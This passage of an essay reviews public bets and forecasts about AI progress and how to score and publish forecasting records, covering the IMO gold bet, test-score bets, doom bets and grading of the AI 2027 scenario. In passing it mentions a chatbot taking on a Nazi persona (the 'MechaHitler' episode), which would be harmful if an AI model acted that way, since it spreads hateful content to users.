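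In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold at it within the contest's time limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. They staked what Christiano called epistemic credit. Using 8% and 16%, someone who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano (16/8) if it happened, and Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (92/84) if it didn't. When a commenter objected that this was far too large a shift, Christiano agreed that neither of them had thought very carefully about the question and that it would be reasonable to barely change one's trust in either of them.

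Yudkowsky limited his possible gain by saying "at least" 16%. Christiano invited him to raise the number, then treated it as exactly 16%. If Yudkowsky had believed 40% and said so, a gold would have counted five to one in his favour.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both announced systems that had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. That score was just enough for gold. Christiano had already said, in a comment on Manifold's play-money market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July had fully solved enough of the 2025 problems. The July announcements met that test, so Yudkowsky won the bet.

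The bet's wording could have caused trouble if the result had been closer. Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano meant an AI built before the contest. Manifold traders argued over whether a newer model solving an old contest's problems would count. Christiano said he would have given about 10% to a version that allowed attempts at the 2025 problems until the end of the year. An opponent can improve the wording only if he reads it carefully, and Christiano said that Yudkowsky had never stepped in to correct the definition.

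The result was good evidence that Christiano had underestimated the speed of mathematical progress. He wrote that public progress had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had said beforehand that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, though by less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems. Neither system solved the hardest problem in 2025.

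However, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals were little evidence of new abilities. By bad luck, the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any AI had solved before. Epoch AI saw the main achievement as reliability, since each system had only one chance to submit its proofs.

The medal didn't settle the original argument either, since both a fast but steady rise in ability and a sudden jump would have produced it. One commenter guessed that most people working in deep learning would have put the chance of a medal even higher than Yudkowsky did. If so, he was right to side with them on mathematics, but that gives little reason to trust him over them on catastrophe. Christiano admitted he was uneasy about this and would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual view.

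### Sceptics who bet on test scores

In April 2022, a post on LessWrong gave a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. It urged leaders of the effective altruism movement to sound the alarm. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both studied trends in AI, thought this was badly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it.

Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven milestones:

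- a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge
- a score above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
- a score above 80% on the hardest programming problems in a benchmark called APPS
- a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad
- a single training run that used either $1 billion of hardware or more than 10^30 arithmetic operations
- a robot that can wash dishes and put them away about as fast as a person, without breaking any
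- a self-driving Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

They would win if no more than one of these had happened by the deadline. They offered even odds on a deadline of 1 January 2026, or three to one in their favour on a deadline of 1 January 2030.

The 2030 odds were a weak way to express scepticism. Someone who took that version would risk $3,000 to win $1,000, so they needed to be more than 75% sure that at least two milestones would happen, while Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning. One commenter complained that someone who gave short timelines a 30% chance, as the LessWrong post did, could decline the bet without contradicting themselves. The reply was that the milestones were much easier than AGI, so that person should give them a much higher chance than 30%.

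Two people took the bet. By November 2022 Barnett expected to lose, and he conceded in March 2023, almost three years before the earlier deadline. Besiroglu conceded that December. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett said that his timelines had been too long and that he hadn't thought hard enough about the milestones. If he had extended the existing trends, he would have seen that he was likely to lose unless progress slowed a lot. He was surprised that more people hadn't bet against him.

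Barnett and Besiroglu clearly lost on how fast test scores would rise, but that didn't show that the alarm was justified. Barnett had argued that there is a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy. The bet couldn't test that argument, because they could lose on exam results alone, even if no robot could do the dishes. The person who wrote the original post had meanwhile retracted it as unconstructive, and took the even-odds version of the bet.

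By January 2023 Barnett was betting on the other side. ChatGPT had just earned a D on one of Caplan's labour economics exams, and Caplan thought enthusiasm about AI looked like mass hysteria. He thought at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan agreed to give an AI of Barnett's choice his six most recent midterm exams by 30 January 2029. Barnett wins $500 if it gets an A or A− on at least five; otherwise Caplan does. Barnett paid his $500 in advance. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok. Barnett presumably gets his own $500 back if he wins, though the terms don't specify this.

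Three months later, GPT-4 took the same exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed and got an A. Caplan, in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, wrote that he had expected a C that year and a B within three years, and that "Base rates have clearly failed me." He suspected the answers were in the training data, but friends assured him they weren't. GPT-4 then took an exam he had written later and got another A, scoring 74 out of 90, as he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

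Caplan didn't concede, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. The bet isn't due until 2029. According to Barnett in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Caplan had won 24 bets in a row when he accepted this one, and losing it would end his streak.

The exams changed Caplan's mind about the software but not about the economy. He later bet Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that AI won't dramatically change world output by the end of 2044. Under the terms Caplan gives in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if output in any year is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise, Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky can therefore expect to make money only if his chance of winning is above about 17%. Caplan still expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity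 did. An advocate who wants to persuade people like him about the economy would do better to bet on the economy than on exams.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, tried to cover a much wider range of abilities. In their post of December 2024, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they listed ten tasks. AI would have to:

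- follow the plot of a new film and know when to laugh
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing anything
- master almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without making up cases
- produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
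- write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays worthy of an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- translate mathematical proofs into a form that software can check

Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, according to judges both men accept. He risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so he needs to be more than 91% sure of winning for the bet to be worthwhile, while Marcus needs only a 9% chance. The two men added a note asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from these odds. That request is fair, because a sceptic who is 95% sure of winning would accept the same terms.

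Both men promised to donate their own stakes whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charities. Their reputations are at risk, but the loser will give up no more money than the winner.

The bet is still open, and the judges may take months to decide after the deadline. At the start of 2025, the 54 forecasters who had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. AI has improved a great deal since, so that forecast is now of little use. Even if AI can do all seven other tasks, Brundage still needs it to produce a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery. The famous theorems that AI reportedly proved in late 2026 could help him, if the proofs hold up and the judges count mathematics as science.

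Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general. We would learn much less from a win for Marcus, because AI might have managed seven tasks and failed only because its novels were mediocre. Long lists of conditions often make one side's win less informative in this way. Freddie deBoer, another critic of AI hype, has bet that the American economy will remain fairly normal until 14 February 2029. According to *zeshen's Shortform*, the terms require that unemployment be no higher than 18%, that no official category of occupation have lost half its jobs, and that several other conditions hold. In *AI and the Economy*, the economist Arnold Kling gives deBoer about a 60% chance of winning and points out that he would lose if a single condition failed, perhaps because of some tiny occupation. If deBoer loses that way, the economy may still be normal.

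### Betting on catastrophe

Someone who expects AI to kill everyone can't make an ordinary bet on it, because she couldn't collect if she won. Yudkowsky and Caplan avoided this problem in January 2017 by having Caplan pay up front. According to Caplan (2017), he gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth.

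The pessimist gets the money up front, so he can spend it before any catastrophe. Whether the bet is a good deal for him depends partly on interest rates. If Yudkowsky could earn 2% a year above inflation, his $100 would be worth $100 × 1.02^13, or about $129, after 13 years. He owes $200 if the world survives and nothing if it doesn't. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, he expects to owe $200 × (1 − *p*), which is less than $129 only when *p* is above about 35%. Someone who put the risk at 20% would be very worried about AI but should still turn the bet down.

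| Yearly interest above inflation | What $100 becomes in 13 years | Chance of catastrophe needed for the pessimist to profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 50% |
| 2% | $129 | 35% |
| 4% | $167 | 17% |
| 5.5% | $201 | About 0% |

At 5.5%, the bet is an ordinary market-rate loan. Caplan said he saw it mainly as a bet that interest rates would stay below that level. Someone who could otherwise borrow only at 10% might take his terms without believing in any catastrophe.

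We therefore can't conclude from the bet that Yudkowsky put the risk at more than 35%. He said it wasn't a strong statement of his beliefs. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, including one that the Go program AlphaGo wouldn't beat the champion Lee Sedol, while Caplan kept winning his bets. Yudkowsky joked that he wanted to use Caplan's luck to help the world survive.

The optimist also risks not being repaid, since a person who expects the world to end may not save for the future. Collateral reduces that risk, but it ties up the pessimist's money when the purpose of the bet is to give him money to use now. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, took the pessimist's side of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, which runs to the end of 2027. In the discussion below the post, a critic argued that a pessimist would do better to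 donate his own money to the campaign immediately than to lock up twice as much as the bet would bring in. When a cheaper loan was suggested, the reply was that the only loans available were backed by cryptocurrency and cost about 10% a year.

A worse problem is that the pessimist can't build credibility with this bet, because nobody will be around to see that she was right if the world doesn't survive. If it does survive, everyone sees her pay up. She may still have good reasons to want the money now.

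Betting on something that should happen before the catastrophe works better, although the two can be hard to separate. Christiano offered Yudkowsky a bet that the world economy would grow by more than 10% a year for four years in a row before 2045, an outcome he gave a 25% chance. Yudkowsky would win if the world seemed likely to end before four such years could pass. Christiano admitted this was unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end. MacAskill's bet avoids the problem by requiring only one year of explosive growth and paying as soon as the official figures show it.

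### Do bets deserve this much attention?

Each of these bets is a single data point, and its result can depend on exactly how the bettors defined the outcome. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025) staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. They defined a crash as two of three things: OpenAI's yearly revenue falling below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falling below $400 million, or Nvidia's data-centre revenue falling below $8.5 billion in a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic now earn many times those amounts, so Remmelt, who bet on the crash, has almost certainly lost. But AI companies could have lost most of their stock market value without meeting any of the three conditions.

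The remedy is to make more bets and treat each as a small part of a larger record. The loser can still learn a lot from a single bet. Barnett rethought his timelines after looking properly at the trends he had bet against, and Caplan publicly gave up a rule of thumb he had relied on for years.

Some people distrust bets because betting can bring status in the circles where it is common. They would be more impressed by someone who had quietly made a lot of money in anonymous prediction markets. Such a record would be better evidence of skill, but it can't help the minister unless the forecaster reveals it. Wanting status can also make people more careful, since they will lose some if they lose the bet.

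Public bets do harm when attention shifts from the question to the people betting. The economist Tyler Cowen lost a bet on unemployment to Caplan and complained that the ending had become about the two men's relative status. Readers of Caplan's post about it (2016) learned little about unemployment and instead disagreed about whether Caplan was gloating and whether Cowen was a sore loser.

A public bet looks most like showing off when nobody has accepted it. In 2022 Vivek Wadhwa and Gary Marcus challenged Musk over his views on AI in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000*. Marcus writes in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that he later offered a bet against Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any person by about the end of 2025, and that an investor offered to raise the stakes to $10 million. These offers show some confidence, but the person making the offer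 risks no money until someone accepts, and a famous billionaire is unlikely to accept. Offering to bet a smaller sum with anyone who disagrees, as Barnett and Besiroglu did, is more convincing.

Most of the stakes are small compared with the bettors' wealth. A reader commenting on the announcement of Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky mocked the idea of proving one's sincerity about "the most weighty matters of the day" with trivial sums. The complaint would be fair if Caplan risked only $100, but he also risks the betting record that got him into a national newspaper. Andrew Ho has $200,000 at stake on slow growth. Others have staked their careers on their forecasts. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, a machine-learning engineer offers $1,000 against $100 that AGI will arrive within five years. He says he can't afford more because he left a well-paid job three years earlier to work on AI safety. His career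 is better evidence of sincerity than the $1,000, but nobody can infer from it which year he expects AGI or when to count him as wrong.

Finding something to bet on can take longer than the argument itself. Caplan and Karnofsky needed about a month to agree on their terms, and Barnett called it "really damn hard" to come up with good bets on AI timelines. Christiano suggested half a dozen subjects to Yudkowsky, including how much companies would spend on AI and where the profits would come from, but Yudkowsky replied that he cared much less about these than Christiano did. They also looked for an event that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he too could make a surprising prediction, but found no clean disagreement that would be settled before the end of the world.

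A failed search for a bet isn't always a waste of time, because it shows that the two sides expect much the same near future, so neither can claim that the next few years will prove them right. Even so, people shouldn't spend months searching. Moll and MacAskill found a bet quickly because they disagreed about a number that the US government already publishes every quarter.

Yudkowsky thought Christiano didn't need him as an opponent. He said Christiano could start building a reputation by writing down whatever he found both bold and predictable about the next five years, and that it would be even better if Yudkowsky disputed some of it. His examples of people who had earned credit this way were Demis Hassabis, who had predicted that deep learning would work and that he could use it to conquer Go, and Dario Amodei, who had predicted that simply making language models bigger would keep improving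 them.

Kokotajlo's career supports this view, since *What 2026 looks like* won him an audience without a bet. But Christiano replied that most of what he believed wasn't bold, and that he and Yudkowsky mostly had modest disagreements. A forecaster who says 60% where others say 40% won't seem prophetic, but she can win money by betting against them if she is right. Another critic objected that Yudkowsky's examples were too vague to score. When a forecaster has no opponent, admirers can pick out the bold predictions that succeeded and forget the others.

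An advocate with a bold prediction should therefore publish it without waiting for someone to bet against her, and word it as an opponent would have demanded. If she disagrees only modestly with others, she will gain more from a bet. She can post an open offer with her probability, the odds, a limit on the total stakes and a closing date, and keep it visible even if nobody takes it.

Winning a bet may still not persuade anyone. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* asks readers how to turn such wins into "people actually updating". Christiano had the best answer when, more than three years before the gold medal happened, he wrote down how much it would change his mind. Karnofsky and Caplan require the loser to concede publicly within three months of a clear result. Other bettors could copy that clause and have each side write down what it will believe if it loses.

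## Scoring the record and publishing it

After a few years of forecasts and bets, a forecaster can summarize her record with a *scoring rule*, a formula that turns each probability and its outcome into a penalty. Forecasters mostly use two. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The *logarithmic score* is the average natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened, with the minus sign dropped. Lower is better for both. Someone who says 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69.

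Suppose an advocate published three forecasts in January and checks them in December.

| Forecast for the year | Her probability | Did it happen? | Squared penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| An AI company reports the theft of a model's code | 70% | No | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| Congress passes a law on advanced AI | 20% | No | 0.04 | 0.22 |
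| Average | | | 0.18 | 0.51 |

Most of her penalty comes from the theft that didn't happen. If she had said 99% instead of 70%, the squared penalty would have doubled to 0.98, and the logarithmic penalty would have risen almost fourfold to 4.6. At 100% the logarithmic penalty would have been infinite.

The difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between their forecasts. Yudkowsky gave 16% to an AI winning a gold medal and Christiano gave 8%, so when an AI won one, their penalties were 1.83 and 2.53. The difference of about 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, because Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability. The Brier score is easier to explain to a minister, but because it squares errors, it barely distinguishes someone who gives a catastrophe 2% from someone who gives it zero. Anyone who forecasts rare disasters should therefore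 publish both scores.

### Why honest probabilities score best

If the advocate believed the theft was 70% likely but wrote 90% because it sounded more urgent, she should expect a squared penalty of 0.01 with probability 0.7 and 0.81 with probability 0.3, an average of 0.25. If she wrote 70%, the penalty would be 0.09 or 0.49, an average of 0.21. In general, if she believes *q* and writes *p*, her average squared penalty is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². She can't reduce the first part, which comes from her uncertainty about the event. The second part is zero only when she writes what she believes. The logarithmic score also gives her a lower average penalty for writing what she believes, with 0.61 for 70% and 0.76 for 90%.

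Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome removes the incentive to exaggerate. If the penalty were just the gap, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect to lose 0.42 by writing 70% and only 0.30 by writing 100%.

These calculations assume that the forecaster wants a good average score. Someone who only cares about finishing first among hundreds may do better with extreme probabilities, since a few reckless forecasters usually get lucky and finish at the top. Scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions, because someone who forecasts only near-certainties will get a Brier score close to zero without any particular skill.

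### What a hit rate leaves out

A hit rate ignores the probabilities. The website AI Forecast Ledger lists the Olympiad gold medal as a hit for Yudkowsky, although he committed to a probability of "at least" 16%. At 16%, his squared penalty was 0.71, far worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%. He deserves credit for beating Christiano, whose penalty was 0.85, but a reader who sees "hit" will assume that he expected the medal.

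A good forecaster should also expect some forecasts to be wrong. Cotra gave 80% to five tasks for 2026 and wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she expected to be right about four of them. Forecasters whose 80% predictions all come true over a long record have been too cautious, and anyone who relied on their numbers would have prepared for the wrong things.

### How many forecasts a record needs

We can't learn much about Cotra's forecasting skill from five forecasts. If each has an 80% chance of being right and they are independent, she has a 74% chance of getting at least four right. A less able forecaster, with a 65% chance of being right on each, would have a 43% chance of doing the same.

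We need about 56 independent forecasts to reliably tell a forecaster who is right 80% of the time from a rival who is right 65% of the time. We could set the pass mark at 43 correct. The rival would average about 36 and pass by luck less than 5% of the time, while the stronger forecaster would average about 45 and pass nearly four times in five. If we have to estimate the rival's rate from a separate record, each forecaster needs about 110 forecasts.

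Few advocates will publish that many, but they need fewer if their forecasts are bold. For example, the fast view gives Event B from earlier a 60% chance, and the slow view gives it 10%. If the fast view is right, each such forecast multiplies a listener's odds by about 2.1 (averaged on a logarithmic scale), so four of them move her from even odds to about 20 to 1. In the comparison between 80% and 65%, each forecast multiplies her odds by less than 1.06, so reaching 20 to 1 takes about 55 forecasts.

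AI forecasts don't succeed or fail independently, although all of this assumes they do. If progress speeds up, forecasts about test scores, revenue and hacking all tend to come out too low. The forecasters Todd reviewed had mostly made the same mistake on question after question, expecting slower progress than occurred.

Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation *r*, which is 0 for independent forecasts and 1 for forecasts that always succeed or fail together. If every pair among *n* forecasts has correlation *r*, they carry as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. For 20 forecasts correlated at 0.3, that is 20/6.7, or about 3. Adding more barely helps, because 100 such forecasts are still equivalent to about 3, and the limit is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Forecasts can match 56 independent ones only if their correlation is below 1/56, or about 0.018.

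The 0.3 correlation is only an illustration, and the true figure will vary with the questions, but correlation makes a long list of forecasts weaker evidence of skill than its length suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the AI Digest survey, which covered a single year, so a high rank in that survey is mild evidence of skill. A forecaster can lower the correlation by mixing subjects that depend on different things and by spreading her forecasts over several years, since the speed of progress may differ from year to year.

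Comparing two forecasters on the same questions removes some of the luck, because a surprise that hurts both equally doesn't change the gap between their scores. This helps least in the most important dispute, where one forecaster expects fast progress and the other slow, because a surprise in the pace of progress helps one and hurts the other.

### How fast is the world moving through *AI 2027*?

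*AI 2027* mostly gives its events dates and quantities rather than probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead estimated how fast real events were progressing compared with the story. Their "pace of progress" multiplier is 1 if events are on schedule, 2 if they are happening twice as fast as in the story, and 0.5 if they are happening half as fast. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out at the start of April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that figure in October. The increase took about six months instead of the two or three in the story, which gives a multiplier between a third and a half.

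They graded the world as it stood at the end of 2025:

| Measure | In *AI 2027* | In reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Well behind |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Corrected curve, or the graph first published | | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October | Well behind |
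| How much AI speeds up AI research | Rising from an estimate made in early 2025 | About where that estimate had started | Far behind |
| Computing power | | | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

In February 2026 they summarized this as roughly 65%, though they could have defended quite different numbers. Averaging within each category and then across categories gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the details. Weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The results differ because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Computing power therefore made up nearly half of the equally weighted average, but was only one of several categories. The two preferred averaging by category because they see computing power as less central than what AI can do. That is a good reason, and they deserve credit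 for putting the less flattering number in the headline.

The choice matters because they use the multiplier to predict dates. In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, starting 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, 21 months become about 32, and the process starts in late 2027. At 84% they become 25, and it starts in May. (Lifland and Kokotajlo then moved their dates later, to a start in mid-2028, because they expect growth in computing power and staff to slow.)

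The two figures for METR's time horizon come from a mistake in the original graph. In April 2025 the team shared a curve of how time horizons would grow if the story came true, but it didn't match a typical run of their own model. A critic who writes as titotal pointed this out, along with other errors, and the team awarded titotal a $500 bounty. At the end of 2025, progress was slightly ahead of a curve the model does produce, but a third behind the published graph (0.66). Lifland and Kokotajlo gave both figures and explained the difference. A public record should put the 0.66 first, because readers saw the published graph and couldn't have known which curve the team meant to draw.

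The research speed-up raises a similar problem. The team wrote the scenario before METR published its finding that AI tools were slowing experienced programmers down, and overestimated how much AI was already helping. By the end of 2025, the estimated speed-up had only reached the level they had assumed at the start. They were right to count this error, because the starting level was part of what they told readers. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that this "arguably" makes the grade unfairly harsh, since there had been real progress during the year.

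By July, with more data, the estimate had risen to about 75%. In August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90% and worked with 75%. It also removed old predictions from the list, in particular those about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025, and declined to grade the computing budget of the story's Chinese company for lack of data. Removing expired predictions makes sense for measuring how fast AI is moving now, but a track record has to keep its misses, and SWE-bench was among the scenario's clearest. To tell how much of the rise came from new evidence and how much from the changed list, readers would have to work through the group's spreadsheet.

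Lifland and Kokotajlo assessed the parts of the story without numbers by adding comments to the text, such as "seems correct" and "fairly accurate". They judged most of it to be on pace. As predicted, companies advertised AI assistants that could shop and book trips, and few people used them. Coding agents also began to work more like employees, but not especially through office chat programs, which the story had predicted. In the story, the leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was at most two months. They admitted that their description of how companies train models to follow a written set of principles was already true when they published it. They weren't sure how to treat the "MechaHitler" episode, in which a chatbot took on a Nazi persona, because they had predicted no more incidents that extreme unless a user deliberately provoked one.

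By August, one of their forecasts was more clearly wrong. In the story, the Chinese government starts taking AI seriously in mid-2026, merges the country's AI projects and makes acquiring computing power a priority. They saw no sign of this. They were about right that Chinese models would be six months behind, as one index puts the gap at seven months.

Readers found problems that the graders had missed. One pointed out that companies now release new models within weeks, while the story suggests that they keep them private for months, and the AI Futures Project agreed that it should have mentioned this. Another asked how predictions about Agent-1, the story's AI at the end of 2025, could be mostly right when the original graph implied that Agent-1 could do tasks lasting between a week and a month, which no real AI was close to doing. A third objected to the claim that AI's ability to help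 make biological weapons was on track, because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their risk levels as a precaution when they couldn't rule the ability out, not because they had found it.

Other critics doubt the measures themselves. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares the scenario with OpenAI's data on the work its staff give to AI. The length of the tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied. Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, so this covers only part of the industry. But if he is right, a multiplier of 1.04 on METR's tidy test problems is weak evidence about ordinary research.

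Even with an agreed multiplier, we need rival forecasts to judge whether *AI 2027* was a good one. If the world moves at 70% of the story's pace, Kokotajlo and his co-authors were too fast by a factor of about 1.4, while a rival who had expected 30% of that pace would have been too slow by a factor of 2.3. This comparison requires the rival's numbers from April 2025, and few rivals published any.

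### Grading yourself and being graded

The State of AI Report has graded its own predictions for longer than almost anyone else in the field. It gives each prediction a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and a year later marks it as a hit, a partial hit or a miss, with a one-line reason. The report says it never edits the original wording or quietly revises a verdict. Its 48% hit rate counts only the 33 full hits, and rises to 57% if each of the 13 partial hits counts as half.

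The authors advise readers to treat the partial hits "with appropriate suspicion", which is warranted because counting all 13 as full hits would raise the rate by 19 points, to 67%. That is more than the difference between a forecaster who is right 80% of the time and one who is right 65% of the time, and it depends entirely on how generously the authors score themselves. Partial hits were also more common than usual in their latest round, making up five of the ten results, against two full hits.

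Their analysis of the misses is more useful than the total. They often had the direction right but the date wrong. In 2018 they predicted that access to chip firms in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. They marked it as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. They don't claim credit for this, because they think a forecast with a deadline should count as wrong if it hasn't come true by then. They also report doing worse on geopolitics and investment (38% each) than on what companies would do (75%). The difference is plausible, but they made only four predictions on each of the first two subjects, so one different verdict would move either figure by up to 25 points.

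An outside grader has no reason to favor the forecaster, but also chooses which forecasts to grade. AI Forecast Ledger collects "the loudest public predictions about AI", writes a grading rule for each, and has two AI models check the verdicts without seeing each other's answers. As of 4 September 2026, it had settled five of its 11 forecasts and counted one as a hit. That 20% hit rate is weak evidence of poor skill, because loud predictions are often reckless and five outcomes are compatible with almost any level of skill. The site also writes some of its rules after the fact, as it did for Hinton's claim about radiologists.

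The list changes too. On 15 August AI Forecast Ledger had 12 forecasts, with the same five settled. Three weeks later one open forecast was gone, and the number "on track" had risen from one to three. There may be good reasons for this, and the site keeps a dated history for each remaining claim, but to trust the total, a reader also needs to know what was removed and why.

Forecasters who grade themselves know what they meant and have the patience to go through every line. Outsiders can be stricter and less forgiving of vague wording. It is probably best for the forecaster to write the scoring rules in advance and for somebody else to apply them.

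### A dispute about records nobody had published

In May 2022 the pseudonymous writer Jotto999 started a long argument on LessWrong about who is entitled to claim a track record. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) accused Yudkowsky of talking as though he had an excellent record on AI when he had never published one. It compared him to a financial pundit who always warns of a recession and takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 argued that forecasts count as a record only if they are registered in advance, clear enough that people agree on what happened, expressed as probabilities, and numerous enough to rule out luck or cherry-picking.

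The quarrel began with Metaculus. That April its forecasters had brought their date for a weak form of AGI about five years closer, and Yudkowsky mocked them for updating in "excruciatingly predictable directions" that he had anticipated years before. He asked what their forecast would look like in three more years. In May, after DeepMind unveiled Gato, a single model that could play games and chat, the forecasters brought the date closer again by about as much. But Yudkowsky had never entered his own forecast on the site, so nobody could compare it with theirs.

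Yudkowsky replied that his April question had implied a prediction that came true within a month, and he claimed it as a success. Eli Tyre, another commenter, answered that if the date hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question or, more likely, everyone would have forgotten it. A commenter called artifex replied that the Metaculus date jumps around so much that another five-year drop within three years was 80% likely, and also expected a five-year rise. Artifex later reported that both had happened, so predicting one of them was no sign of unusual foresight.

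Kokotajlo thought the post was unfair. He pointed out that none of the quotations showed Yudkowsky claiming a great track record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo also thought Yudkowsky was right about the substance, since Gato combined already published ideas and Metaculus should have moved sooner. He believed his own AGI forecasts were better than the typical one on Metaculus, but he admitted that he didn't have much of a record either, and he said it was reasonable for outsiders to trust Metaculus over him or Yudkowsky. That is a good model for anyone in the same situation, because he kept his opinion without asking strangers to take it on trust.

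The commenters also tried to settle who had won Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would take off, because Yudkowsky had claimed to have done better. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's view had held up better overall, since Hanson had expected human-level AI to take centuries and had put his faith in specialised systems. But Yudkowsky had argued that a small group might build an AI that rapidly overtook the rest of the world, and by 2022 AI projects cost billions of dollars. Another commenter, habryka, replied that small teams had still built some of the most important models. They could not settle the argument because neither debater had written down in 2008 what would count as winning.

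Yudkowsky's defenders had some fair points. He had said he feared his spoken probabilities would be "stupider than my intuitions", and one of them argued that he could see the direction of events without knowing enough to name a date. Jotto999 answered that a very uncertain person can publish a very wide range, and that people get better at stating probabilities with practice. Others complained that the post singled out one man when hardly anyone in the field had a scored record. One defender thought the post defined a track record too narrowly, because people would normally count Linus Pauling's chemistry, and his bad arguments for huge doses of vitamin C, as relevant to his track record even though he hadn't attached probabilities to them.

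This last objection is right about how we judge people we know well. A colleague who has read Yudkowsky for 15 years has plenty of evidence about his judgement. But the minister hasn't read him, and she can't tell a fair summary of his writing from a flattering one. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* is persuasive as a rule about what to claim to strangers.

### Rules for publishing

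The forecaster should keep one public page with the exact words, date and probability of every forecast she has made since a stated day. It should include forecasts from interviews, where Amodei made his most famous one in answer to a question about jobs. If she gave no probability, she can mark the forecast as unscored, but she shouldn't add a number later. Expired, cancelled and embarrassing forecasts should stay on the page. She should also group forecasts that depend on the same thing, such as the overall speed of progress, so that readers don't count one lucky guess as several successes.

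A forecaster should choose her graders in advance. Some of Cotra's tasks for 2026 are too expensive to test properly, so she announced beforehand that she would rely on the judgement of friends who understand AI well. That is better than deciding afterwards, but sceptics would prefer one of those friends to be a sceptic. A forecaster can name two graders, one chosen by her critics, and publish both sets of verdicts. If one grader gives her 48% and the other 67%, readers can see how much her score depends on the grader's generosity. She should also decide in advance how much credit a partly correct forecast gets.

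A forecasting record needs a baseline for comparison. The State of AI Report says a coin toss is the wrong baseline for its predictions, since most are about unlikely events, but it doesn't offer another number. It invites readers to vote on the nine predictions still open for 2027, and those votes could serve as a baseline if they were recorded as probabilities. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* compares Aschenbrenner's date for AGI, 2027, with the Metaculus median of 2033 and the 2040 date from a large survey of AI researchers, which shows how far his forecast was from the others.

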